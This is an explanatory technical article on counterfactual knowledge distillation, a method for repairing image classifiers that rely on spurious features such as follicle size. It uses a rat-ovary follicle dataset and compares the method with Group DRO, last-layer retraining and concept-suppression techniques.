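# Counterfactual knowledge distillation: correcting image classifiers with expert-annotated counterfactuals

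## Classifiers that are right for the wrong reason

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is a method for repairing image classifiers, programs that sort images into classes. It is meant for classifiers that give mostly correct answers by relying on something that only happens to accompany the right answer in their training data. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. The team, from the Technische Universität Berlin, the chemical company BASF and several partner institutes, had met this fault in a toxicology task, counting follicles in the ovaries of rats. The task is a convenient example of the problem because its numbers are small enough to work through by hand.

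### Follicles, cells and size

A follicle is an egg cell wrapped in supporting cells called granulosa cells. Follicles are called primordial while they are dormant and growing once they begin to develop. Some chemicals destroy egg cells, and toxicologists check for this damage by counting follicles in thin slices of ovary from treated and untreated rats. Guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prescribe the count. According to the accompanying guidance, OECD (2026), the state of the ovary and its follicle counts may be the only measures of fertility for females exposed before birth. Counting is slow and takes highly trained staff, so Carboni, Marxfeld and colleagues (2021) tried using neural networks for it in *A Workflow for the Performance of the Differential Ovarian Follicle Count*.

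The two types of follicle are distinguished by their granulosa cells. In the CFKD papers, a primordial follicle has a single flattened layer of these cells around the egg cell, while a growing follicle has two or more layers, visible as rings. Growing follicles are also larger on average, but size doesn't determine the type, so a large follicle with one ring is still primordial.

The papers call the ring count the *causal feature*, meaning the feature that decides the class by the task's definition. "Causal" here does not refer to what makes a follicle grow. Size is a *spurious feature*, or *confounder*, because it correlates with the class in the training data without determining it. If a classifier relies on size, a chemical that changes how large follicles become would change the counts of both types even though no follicle had changed type. How much this matters depends on the laboratory's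 procedure. The original guideline, OECD (2011), allows laboratories to add primordial and small growing follicles together before comparing treated with untreated animals, and confusing the two types does not change that total.

Definitions of the two follicle types vary more than the CFKD papers indicate. The 2026 OECD guidance recommends "primordial" for an egg cell with a partial layer of granulosa cells, typically flattened, and "small growing" for one with up to a complete single layer of cube-shaped cells. A follicle with one full ring of cube-shaped cells is therefore growing under that guidance, but primordial if follicles are classified only by their number of rings. *Use of a Small Animal Radiation Research Platform (SARRP) facilitates analysis*, a radiation study in mice, also classifies such follicles as growing. CFKD works with either definition, but a laboratory would have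 to choose one before anyone could say which of the classifier's answers are wrong.

### What overall accuracy hides

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, released a dataset of 1,507 follicle images and sorted them by type and size:

| | Small | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 | 931 |
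| Growing | 117 | 459 | 576 |
| Total | 893 | 614 | 1,507 |

Each of the four inner cells of the table is a *group*: all images that share both a class and a value of the spurious feature. The large primordial and small growing follicles form the *minority groups*, where the usual link between type and size breaks. (Size is really continuous. The cut between small and large is a convenience, and many follicles lie close to it.)

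A rule that labels every small follicle primordial and every large one growing gets 776 + 459 = 1,235 of the 1,507 images right, or about 82%. This is a high score for a rule that doesn't use the cells, the only feature that matters.

Two other measures expose it. *Average group accuracy* (AGA) is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, each group counting equally however many images it has:

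AGA = (accuracy on small primordial + large primordial + small growing + large growing) / 4

*Worst group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest of the four group accuracies. The size rule gets everything right in two groups and everything wrong in the other two, so its AGA is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50% and its WGA is 0. A rule that calls every follicle primordial without looking at the image has an overall accuracy of 62% and also has an AGA of 50%, so measuring the follicle's size does not improve AGA.

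A classifier that scores well by using a spurious feature is called a *Clever Hans predictor*, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects several cases from the literature. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Another detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from marks that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. This happens partly because neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones when both predict the class. The width of a follicle, for example, is a much simpler feature than the number of cell layers inside it.

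Trained networks are usually less extreme than the pure size rule. When Delzer and Bender trained a standard ResNet-18 on the follicle images, it reached 84.5% overall accuracy on test images, with an AGA of 72.5% and a WGA of 48.1%. So it had learned something besides size, but did no better than chance in its worst group. They had set aside only a tenth of the images for testing, so the WGA is based on few follicles. Bender and colleagues had reported a lower AGA of 65.9% for the uncorrected follicle classifier in 2025. Both AGAs are well below the overall accuracy.

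Developers usually hold back some of the data as a validation set and keep whichever version of the classifier does best on it. If the validation images come from the same pool as the training images, follicle size correlates with follicle type there too. The size rule will again score about 82%, so a developer can miss the problem. Choosing by validation accuracy can even favour the version that uses the shortcut most.

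A second medical dataset, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, and their colour cast differs from hospital to hospital. Delzer and Bender drew 1,000 images from two hospitals so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. Their validation set of 200 images had two images in each minority group. The trained classifier scored 99.0% on it, misclassifying only the two images in one minority group. It scored 55.3% on a separate test set with four groups of equal size, and 9.2% in the worst group.

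The *training* accuracy was 100% in all four groups, so breaking it down by group wouldn't have helped. A network can memorise the eight training images in each minority group. The validation AGA of 75% suggested a problem, but developers often can't compute it because they don't know that hospital colour is the feature to worry about and don't have a label for it on every image.

### How the size shortcut came to light

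Nobody had such a label at the start of the follicle project. Bender and colleagues began in 2023 with about 1,600 rat follicles and their industrial partner's finished model, a detector from the widely used Yolo family. The detector was highly accurate on its test set. They wanted to know how it told the two types of follicle apart, partly because regulators of toxicology laboratories were likely to ask.

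Their first tool was a heatmap, an overlay that marks the pixels on which a decision rests. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed. At the end every pixel holds a share, and the shares add up to the output:

f(x) = R(x₁) + R(x₂) + … + R(xₙ)

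where f(x) is the output for image x and R(xᵢ) is the share of pixel i. Had the detector been counting granulosa layers, the extra rings should have lit up. They didn't. The heatmaps suggested that the detector was doing something else, and gave no clue to what it was.

The team then used *counterfactual images*, realistic and slightly altered versions of an image for which the classifier changes its prediction. Primordial follicles became larger when the target was "growing", and growing follicles became smaller when the target was "primordial". The alterations were not aimed at the rings of cells, which should have changed.

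This is good evidence of a size shortcut, but it may not apply to the original detector. To make the images easier to generate, the team had blacked out everything outside a circle around each follicle and trained a new classifier on the result. The counterfactual images show how this second classifier decides, and the original may have worked differently. The mask could even have made size easier to detect, if larger follicles had wider circles. The finding is still believable because size alone is enough to score 82% on this dataset, so it would be surprising if a network had not used it.

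### Why a heatmap misses size

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's answer. That is often enough to detect reliance on a copyright tag in a corner, since the tag occupies specific pixels that should not affect the answer. Size, however, has no location of its own. A classifier that measures a follicle's width needs the pixels along its edge, and granulosa cells sit just inside that edge, so a heatmap with a bright rim fits the right strategy and the wrong one about equally well.

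Heatmaps are even worse at revealing a reliance on colour. If a whole image is slightly pinker because of one hospital's equipment, every pixel carries the signal, so the heatmap highlights the entire image. And if a classifier answers "primordial" because some structure is absent, there are no pixels to mark. Bender and colleagues list rescaling, colour profile and absence among the things that heatmap methods can miss.

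A heatmap can be ambiguous even when the spurious feature belongs to a visible object. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the 2023 team pasted a copyright tag into the images and made its opacity the spurious feature. The classifier has to inspect the tag's corner whether the tag is strong or faint, so an expert who sees that corner highlighted can't tell which of the two the classifier is responding to.

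The relevance scores in heatmaps do contain information about size, however. Spectral relevance analysis computes heatmaps for many images at deeper layers of the network and sorts them into clusters by similarity. Delzer and Bender applied it to the follicles and recovered the small/large distinction with an accuracy between 63% and 97%, depending on the group. But they knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have got usable clusters out of their datasets. This seriously limits the technique's use for finding faults that nobody suspects yet.

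A counterfactual image partly solves this problem because it shows a change and its direction, such as a follicle getting bigger, tissue getting pinker or a tag fading. The viewer doesn't need a theory of the fault beforehand. However, Bender and colleagues admit that it's hard to see what the counterfactual altered in one face image with an artificial brightness shift, even though they had added the shift themselves.

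### What "counterfactual" means in CFKD

A counterfactual image is an image altered so that the classifier's output changes, and it provides information about the classifier. For example, swelling a primordial follicle to twice its width in an image flips the output from "primordial" to "growing". The altered image does not show how that follicle would have developed or what a chemical would have done to it. In everyday reasoning and causal statistics, by contrast, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as that a patient would have recovered if she had taken the drug.

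A useful counterfactual image has to flip the classifier's output, look like a real image from the dataset, and stay close to the original while differing visibly from it. Flipping the output isn't enough, because faint noise that no human notices can easily do that, and an expert can't judge anything from such an *adversarial example*. The algorithm that produces counterfactuals, the *explainer*, uses a generative model trained on similar images to keep them realistic.

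Suppose the explainer starts from an image of a small primordial follicle and aims for the prediction "growing". If a second ring of granulosa cells appears, the real class has changed along with the prediction, and the image is a *true counterfactual*. If the follicle swells but keeps its single ring, any histologist would still call it primordial, so the classifier is wrong and the image is a *false counterfactual*.

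### The repair in outline

CFKD uses those errors as training data. It starts with the faulty classifier, the *student*, and its existing training images. The explainer generates counterfactual images for them, and a *teacher* compares each original with its altered version and decides whether the causal feature changed. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in most published experiments it is an *oracle*, a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. The current version of the method discards true counterfactuals. It adds false ones to the training data with the label of the original image, then trains the student further on the enlarged set. In the follicle case, the swollen follicle with one ring is labeled "primordial" and added to the large primordial group, which had only 155 images. A growing follicle that shrank but kept its rings likewise joins the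 117 small growing ones. As these groups grow, size becomes a worse predictor of type, and using the cells helps the student more. The cycle can be repeated with the corrected student. To follow its progress without group labels, the developer tracks the *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactual images generated on validation data that the teacher accepts as true.

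## Choosing between reweighting, feature suppression and new images

Repairing a classifier with CFKD requires a generative model and someone to judge thousands of altered images. Two other approaches need neither. *Reweighting* gives images of rare groups more influence in training, and *feature suppression* makes the network less sensitive to the spurious feature without changing the images. For many datasets, one of these is the sensible first choice. They work less well when the minority groups are very small or when nobody knows which image belongs to which group.

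### Group DRO: train for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images, where the loss measures how bad the classifier's answer for an image is. A group with 1% of the images contributes little to that average, so a network can mostly ignore it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this objective:

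minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g for the number of training images in group g, and the sum runs over those images.

Training on only the single worst group at each step tends to be unstable. The algorithm therefore keeps a running weight q_g for every group and updates it as training goes on. In simplified form, each step is:

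q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1

θ ← θ − α · Σ q_g ∇L_g

The constants η and α are step sizes, and the gradient ∇L_g is the direction of change in θ that raises the loss of group g fastest. Suppose there are four groups, each with a starting weight of 0.25, and the loss is 0.1 for each of the two majority groups and 2 for each of the two minority groups. With η = 0.5, one update raises each minority weight to 0.36 and lowers each majority weight to 0.14. The minority groups keep gaining weight until their loss falls to the level of the majority groups' loss.

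This fails if the network can memorise its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, when they trained networks to recognise blond hair with gender as the spurious feature. With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented memorisation and raised Group DRO to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 37.8%, since a network that can't fit every image fits the rare group worst.

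Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training images, gives extra priority to small groups. These groups generalise worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. The smallest training group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA.

### Deep Feature Reweighting: retrain only the last layer

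Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, while Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs them only for a small set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, observe that a network with a shortcut has often learned the causal feature too. They trained a network on Waterbirds with no minority images, and it scored 38.4% in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. It could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

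The last layer of a classifier sets those weights. It takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and adds them up into a score for each class. So DFR works in two stages:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the last layer and train a new one on a group-balanced subset, with equally many images from each group.

In the balanced subset the spurious feature no longer predicts the class, so the new layer is less likely to rely on it. The second stage is logistic regression with one setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor. Worst group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, which is similar to Group DRO's performance.

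DFR can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed or have discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case when the spurious feature was a simple handwritten digit, the causal feature was a photograph of a car or truck, and the two matched in every training image. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) also report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining the classifier on features from all layers.

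### Just Train Twice: let the errors find the group

Just Train Twice tries to do without group labels in the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first network briefly and collect the training images it gets wrong into an error set E. They then train a second network in which those images count λ times as much:

loss = λ · Σ over E of ℓ(x, y) + Σ over all other images of ℓ(x, y)

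A network that relies on a shortcut should fail mostly on images where the shortcut fails. Across four image and text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. The developer still needs a validation set with group labels to choose λ and when to stop training the first network. If that network trains for too long, it memorises all the training data and the error set is empty.

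### Suppressing the feature inside the network

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, two methods from the Class Artifact Compensation family, work on the network's internal representation of an image. At any chosen layer, the network turns an image x into a list of numbers a(x), its activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Both methods assume that changing the spurious feature moves this point in roughly the same direction for every image, and they suppress this *concept direction*.

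To find the direction for follicle size, take follicles of one class only, say primordial, so that the number of cell layers stays the same. Label each image t = 1 if the follicle is large and t = 0 if it is small. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compute the direction as

v = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where ā and t̄ are the averages. For a label with two values, this points from the mean activation of the small follicles to the mean activation of the large ones. An older approach trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Dreyer and colleagues tested both by adding an artefact to images and measuring how the activations moved. The formula above matched the average movement with a cosine similarity of over 0.9 (1 would be perfect), against less than 0.6 for the directions from linear classifiers.

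P-ClArC, the "projective" version, removes the differences between images along v. With v scaled to length 1, it replaces the activations a by

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where z is the mean activation of the images without the feature. Suppose a large follicle has a value of 5 along the size direction and small follicles average 2. P-ClArC sets the value to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. It does this to every image, so the later layers can't tell large from small along that direction. If the ring count partly shares the direction, P-ClArC removes some of that information as well.

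RR-ClArC ("right reason") keeps the activations as they are and changes the training loss. Let f be the part of the network after the chosen layer. Its new loss is

L = L_class + λ · (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

L_class is the usual classification loss, and m is a list of numbers that selects which class scores to correct. The term in brackets measures how much the selected output changes when the activations move slightly along v. Squaring it penalises both increases and decreases, so training pushes the network towards the same answer whatever the follicle's size. Unlike P-ClArC, this method lets a developer use m to correct one class without correcting another for which the same feature is legitimate. In both methods, the layers before the chosen one must stay fixed during any further training, or the feature may reappear in a new direction.

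The choice of layer matters a lot and is hard to guess. In a set of blond and non-blond faces, Delzer and Bender found that P-ClArC worked best after the fourth layer. When they changed only how gender was distributed across the classes, it worked best after the sixth. RR-ClArC has more settings, including a λ that they varied from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes to these settings could cause large swings in accuracy.

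### What eight images can teach

Delzer and Bender made most of their datasets scarce on purpose, like the Camelyon17 tissue images described earlier. In the symmetric version of each dataset there are 1,000 images, half in each class, and the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of them. Split 80/20 into training and validation images, the groups look like this:

| | Training images | Validation images |
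|---|---|---|
| Each of the two majority groups | 392 | 98 |
| Each of the two minority groups | 8 | 2 |

DFR's balanced subset can take only eight images from each group, so it holds 32 images and leaves out the other 768. Group DRO trains on all 800 images, but these include only the same 16 minority images.

Reweighting can't add variety to the eight images in a minority group. To give them the same total influence as a majority group of 392, each must count 392 / 8 = 49 times, which has the same effect as including 49 copies of it. If a trait such as a tissue fold occurs in a tenth of all images of that kind, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that eight random ones don't include it, and no choice of weights can then supply it. The concept direction in P-ClArC and RR-ClArC has the same problem, because one end of it is the average of eight images.

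Memorisation makes this worse. The usual loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it pushes the network's output in proportion to 1 − p. For a memorised image with p = 0.999, the push is 0.001. Counting the image 49 times raises this to 0.049, about a tenth of the push from one image on which the network is undecided, with p = 0.5.

Seven of Delzer and Bender's nine uncorrected classifiers had a training accuracy of 100% in every group. They conclude that DFR therefore had little effect on most datasets, since the classifier already had all 32 images right. This probably weakened Group DRO too, because they applied it to these finished classifiers, whereas it normally replaces ordinary training from the start. On the follicle dataset, however, DFR improved the classifier considerably. The smallest group there had 93 training images,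 which gave DFR a balanced subset of 372, and the classifier had only 81.6% of them right beforehand.

Two validation images per minority group are also too few for choosing settings. The accuracy in each group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy (AGA) by 12.5 percentage points. A classifier that guesses on minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Someone who tries dozens of settings will probably find a few that look excellent by luck, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have the most settings to try. Even on the follicles, where the validation groups were larger, Delzer and Bender used the validation images to choose a P-ClArC setting that had a test AGA of 76.6%. Computing the concept direction the other way, with all else equal, would have given 81.1%.

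Reweighting fails when a minority group is empty. A balanced subset would contain no images, and Group DRO can't compute a loss for the empty group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can work with one empty group, provided that the other class contains images both with and without the feature. They fail when both minority groups are empty, because the feature then can't be distinguished from the class.

Empty groups become more likely with each spurious feature added, because each one doubles the number of groups. Suppose a class has 500 images and two independent spurious features, each of which breaks the usual pattern in 2% of images. The expected number of images that break both patterns is 500 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.2.

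### Finding the groups by clustering heatmaps

Everything so far assumes that the groups are labelled. Delzer and Bender also tested the case without group labels, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the heatmap clustering described earlier. If a classifier uses one strategy for most images in a class and another for the rest, their heatmaps should form separate clusters, and each cluster can serve as a group.

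The results depended heavily on the spurious feature. The table gives the share of images in each minority group identified by SpRAy whose spurious feature value SpRAy assigned correctly. The first four rows are for the symmetric 98/2 datasets. Squares is an artificial dataset in which the brightness of a small square decides the class and the background brightness is spurious.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Correct labels in the two minority groups |
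|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a copyright tag | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast of the hospital | No usable group and 73% |
| Blond | Gender | No usable groups |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 76% and 63% |

On Squares the labels were nearly perfect, with two errors among the 11 images in the weaker group. The 20% on Smiling means that SpRAy put 30 images into a group that should have had ten, and only six belonged there. In a balanced subset built from these labels, about four in five of the images meant to represent that group would come from the majority group. Delzer and Bender got usable labels for five of their nine dataset versions, but for neither version of Blond.

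Some of the failures came from SpRAy finding the wrong pattern. In Camelyon17, a few images have a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the colour cast. The Blond images clustered by background colour rather than gender. These patterns may be real shortcuts worth knowing about, but they don't provide the labels that were needed.

SpRAy also took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many layers and settings.

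Wrong labels do harm both in training and when the developer picks the best version. On Smiling, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels produced a version about as good as the best one with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to the choice of a much worse one.

### What CFKD needs instead

CFKD doesn't need explicit group labels. To assign them to follicle images, someone must know that size is the problem and record the size of each follicle. The teacher in CFKD only has to say whether altering an image has changed the follicle's type, which a histologist can do without suspecting anything about size. Bender and colleagues describe this as obtaining group labels implicitly, since an altered image that keeps its class must have changed in some feature that doesn't determine the class.

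CFKD can take the expert more work than labelling the spurious feature by hand. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a dataset of 1,000 images required about 4,000 judgements, which an oracle made in their case. Someone who already knew that a tag's opacity was the problem could label all 1,000 images with a quarter as many decisions, each of them easier. CFKD's advantage is greatest when the spurious feature is unknown or hard to label.

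The larger difference is that CFKD adds images. In the 98/2 case, each class has 392 majority images that the explainer can alter. If it changes only the spurious feature, every altered image adds its own tissue, outline and staining to the minority group. Ideally, the minority group becomes as varied as the majority group. The classifier also currently gets the new images wrong, so they provide the training signal that memorised images lack.

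Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR did badly on Squares partly because it retrains only the last layer, while brightness may be easier to separate in earlier ones. But their version of CFKD also retrained only the last layer, and it came close to the ideal solution on Squares. So the main obstacle for DFR there was probably the lack of suitable images rather than the restriction to the last layer.

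CFKD can work even when minority groups are empty, because it can fill them by altering majority images. Bender and colleagues tested this on Squares and Smiling with a perfect correlation between class and spurious feature, and it still worked. They also expect CFKD to handle several spurious features at once, since it doesn't divide the data into ever smaller groups. This is plausible, but each of their datasets was built around a single known spurious feature.

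CFKD depends on the quality of the generated images. When it failed to improve the classifier on one version of Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, because they lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered tissue was realistic. It also needed the most computation of the five methods they compared, too much for an extensive search over settings. More classes increase the computation further, because the explainer handles one change of class at a time.

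### When reweighting is the better choice

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, but their comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on *held-out* images, which the network hasn't seen before. The features of memorised images differ from those of new images, so a last layer trained on memorised images is poorly suited to new ones. On CelebA, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with held-out images and 80.7% with reused training images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) likewise uses separate parts of the training data for the feature layers and the classification layer.

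Delzer and Bender reused training images. They wanted every method to correct the same classifier with the same data, and they say openly that this probably made DFR less effective. Their version differed from the original in other ways too:

- They fine-tuned the existing last layer, whereas the original method trains a new one from scratch. A new layer starts with a substantial loss even on memorised images, so some of the inertness they saw may come from this choice.
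- They left out the penalty that encourages the last layer to ignore most features. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues' result on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.
- Their networks started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on a large image collection. This affected every method in the study, but DFR relies heavily on good features. On Waterbirds it reached only 53.9% without pretraining.

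Delzer and Bender also treated the two methods' extra data differently. They decided that held-out images would give DFR an unfair advantage, but the oracle that evaluated CFKD's images was trained on a balanced version of the dataset. This is reasonable if the oracle stands in for a human expert. The comparison therefore applies to a laboratory that has an expert but can't get more images.

A laboratory that can get more images should consider putting its effort into collecting them. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Waterbirds with about 500 images, roughly 125 per group. With 93 per group on the follicles, DFR came a close second to CFKD despite its handicaps. It was the best method on the version of Camelyon17 where CFKD did not help. If the spurious feature is known and each minority group has around a hundred images or more, it makes sense to try DFR first, since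 a failed attempt takes only a few minutes.

Developers with smaller datasets have another option if they can train the network again. Kirichenko and colleagues left all the minority images out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. On CelebA this gave 89.0%, better than using them in both stages. The network can't memorise images it never saw, so this would avoid the missing training signal, but eight images per group would still lack variety.

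The table below compares what the methods need. Delzer and Bender measured the running times on small datasets and didn't test Just Train Twice.

| Method | Group labels | Minority images | Generative model | Expert time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training and validation images | Some in every group, ideally hundreds | No | Identify the feature and label every image | Hundreds of passes through the data, under two hours |
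| DFR | Balanced subset and validation images | Some in every group, ideally about 100 held out | No | Identify the feature and label a subset | Very low, a few passes through the data |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images only | Enough for the first network to get some wrong | No | Identify the feature and label the validation set | Two training runs for each setting tried |
| P-ClArC | A representative sample and validation images | At least one class with and without the feature | No | Identify the feature and label a sample | One to two minutes per setting, many settings |
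| RR-ClArC | A representative sample and validation images | At least one class with and without the feature | No | Identify the feature and label a sample | Sometimes over 200 passes per setting, many settings |
| CFKD | None | None | Yes, trained on similar images | Judge the class of up to thousands of altered images | Highest, mostly for generating images |

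## Generating the counterfactual images

CFKD uses most of its computing time to alter images. For each training image, the explainer picks an incorrect class and changes the image until the student predicts that class. Most of the experiments have two classes, so the target is the other one. The hard part is making a visible and realistic change instead of adding the invisible noise of the adversarial examples mentioned earlier.

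### Why changing pixels directly gives noise

For every pixel, one can calculate whether making it brighter would raise or lower the student's probability for the target class, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The simplest search, *gradient ascent*, moves every pixel a little in its favourable direction, recalculates the slopes and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂f_t(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f_t(x) is the student's probability for the target class t, and η sets the step size. The search stops once f_t(x) passes a chosen threshold.

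This changes the prediction quickly but leaves the image looking the same. A classifier converts a raw score, called the *logit*, into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, −4 means about 2%, and 4 means about 98%. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. If shifting one of them by a single brightness level out of 256 changes the student's logit by 0.0001, then shifting all of them by one level, each in the favourable direction, changes it by 4.9. That is enough to overturn a 98% confident answer, though no expert could see the difference.

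*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem geometrically. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, roughly a thin curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Almost every direction from a photograph leads off this surface, and the gradient mostly points off it too. The journal version (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that the classifier's training data lie only on the surface, so training does not determine how the classifier responds to steps away from it.

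### Searching through a generative model

A generative model g turns a list of numbers z, the *latent code*, into an image. If it has learned its training images well, nearly every code gives a realistic picture. The explainer can therefore change the code instead of the pixels:

z ← z + λ · ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z

where λ is again a step size. The whole search goes like this:

1. Find the code z of the original image.
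2. Calculate how the student's probability for the target class changes with each number in z, and take a small step.
3. Decode the new z into an image and run the student on it.
4. Return the image if the probability is above the threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up after a fixed number of steps.

To see why this suppresses noise, let J be the table of slopes that gives the change of every pixel for a small change of every number in z. By the chain rule, one step in z changes the image by about

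Δx ≈ λ · J Jᵀ ∇f_t

where ∇f_t is the pixel gradient from before. J enters twice, so any stretching or shrinking by the generative model counts squared. Suppose one unit of movement in the latent space changes a follicle's width by 5 units, while one unit in another direction adds 0.01 units of pixel noise. The search then multiplies the gradient by 25 along the first direction and by 0.0001 along the second. The gradient may still point mostly towards noise, but the image hardly moves that way.

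For the 2023 version of CFKD, Bender and colleagues used a *normalizing flow* called Glow as the generative model. All layers of a flow are invertible, so each image has exactly one code, which decodes to the same image without losing detail. Flows need a lot of memory, because every layer must hold as many numbers as the image. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried two kinds of generative model that scale better: autoencoders, which lose some detail, and generative adversarial networks, which have no built-in way to find the code of a given image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same update to any off-the-shelf model with a compact latent space, which could save a laboratory from training its own.

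Bender and colleagues changed each image until the student gave the target class a probability of 0.8. To explain a decision, it is enough to stop as soon as the prediction changes, but they went further because new training images right on the decision boundary do little to move it. The usual training loss also corrects worse mistakes more strongly. If the original label still holds, the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 at the boundary and 0.2 at the 0.8 threshold, so the correction is 1.6 times as strong at the threshold (0.8 against 0.5). Going much further would risk losing the connection to the original image. They chose 0.8 by trial and error.

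### Which feature the search changes

Suppose two numbers describe an image, c for the causal feature and s for the spurious one. The sign of c decides the class. In the training data s nearly always has the same sign as c, so most images lie near (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and images with opposite signs form the minority groups. For follicles, c would stand for the rings of cells and s for size. Consider a student that relies mainly on the shortcut:

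logit = c + 3s

An image at (−1, −1) has a logit of −4. The student changes its prediction where c + 3s = 0, and the shortest way there follows the gradient (1, 3). Moving by t · (1, 3) raises the logit by t · (1 + 9) = 10t, so the search needs t = 0.4 and ends at

(−1, −1) + 0.4 · (1, 3) = (−0.6, 0.2)

The spurious feature has changed sign but the causal feature hasn't, so this is a false counterfactual, and it lies in a minority group. With a threshold of 0.8, the logit must reach 1.39, and the search ends at (−0.46, 0.62), further inside that group. If the search continued along the same line, c would change sign too, but only after (0, 2), where the student is 99.8% confident.

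If the student's weights are swapped, so that logit = 3c + s, the same calculation ends at (0.2, −0.6). The causal feature has changed sign and the spurious one hasn't, so this is a true counterfactual. In both cases the explainer follows the student's weights without information about which feature is causal, and the feature with the larger weight changes sign first.

With real images, the explainer isn't given rings and size as two separate numbers. It searches through hundreds or thousands of latent dimensions, and the shortest route through them may not be the shortest in terms of rings and size.

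### What a good counterfactual image needs

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that it isn't enough for an altered image to be realistic and close to the original. A search confined to realistic images can still find adversarial ones. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) even does so on purpose, looking through a flow's latent space for the images that a classifier gets most wrong. Bender and colleagues instead start from criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993, and apply three of them to images:

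- Fidelity means that the image shows how the classifier really decides. One test is the *non-adversarial rate*. The researchers train a second network to imitate the student from a different random start, and count how many of the changed predictions also change in the second network. Noise that exploits one network's particular weights should fail this test.
- Understandability means that few features change. If Δ lists the changes in a set of meaningful features, the *sparsity* score is 1 − (average of the other changes / largest change). A score of 1 means that only one feature changed.
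- Sufficiency means that several images together show the different features on which a decision rests. For two counterfactuals of the same original, the *diversity* score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their changes. It is 0 if both change the same thing and 1 if the changes are at right angles.

These criteria can conflict with making the smallest change. In the example above, the shortest route changed s by 1.2 and c by 0.4. Its length is 1.26 and its sparsity is 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. Changing only s, from −1 to 0.33, also reaches the boundary. That route is slightly longer, at 1.33, but its sparsity is 1. An expert would find the result easier to judge.

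### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

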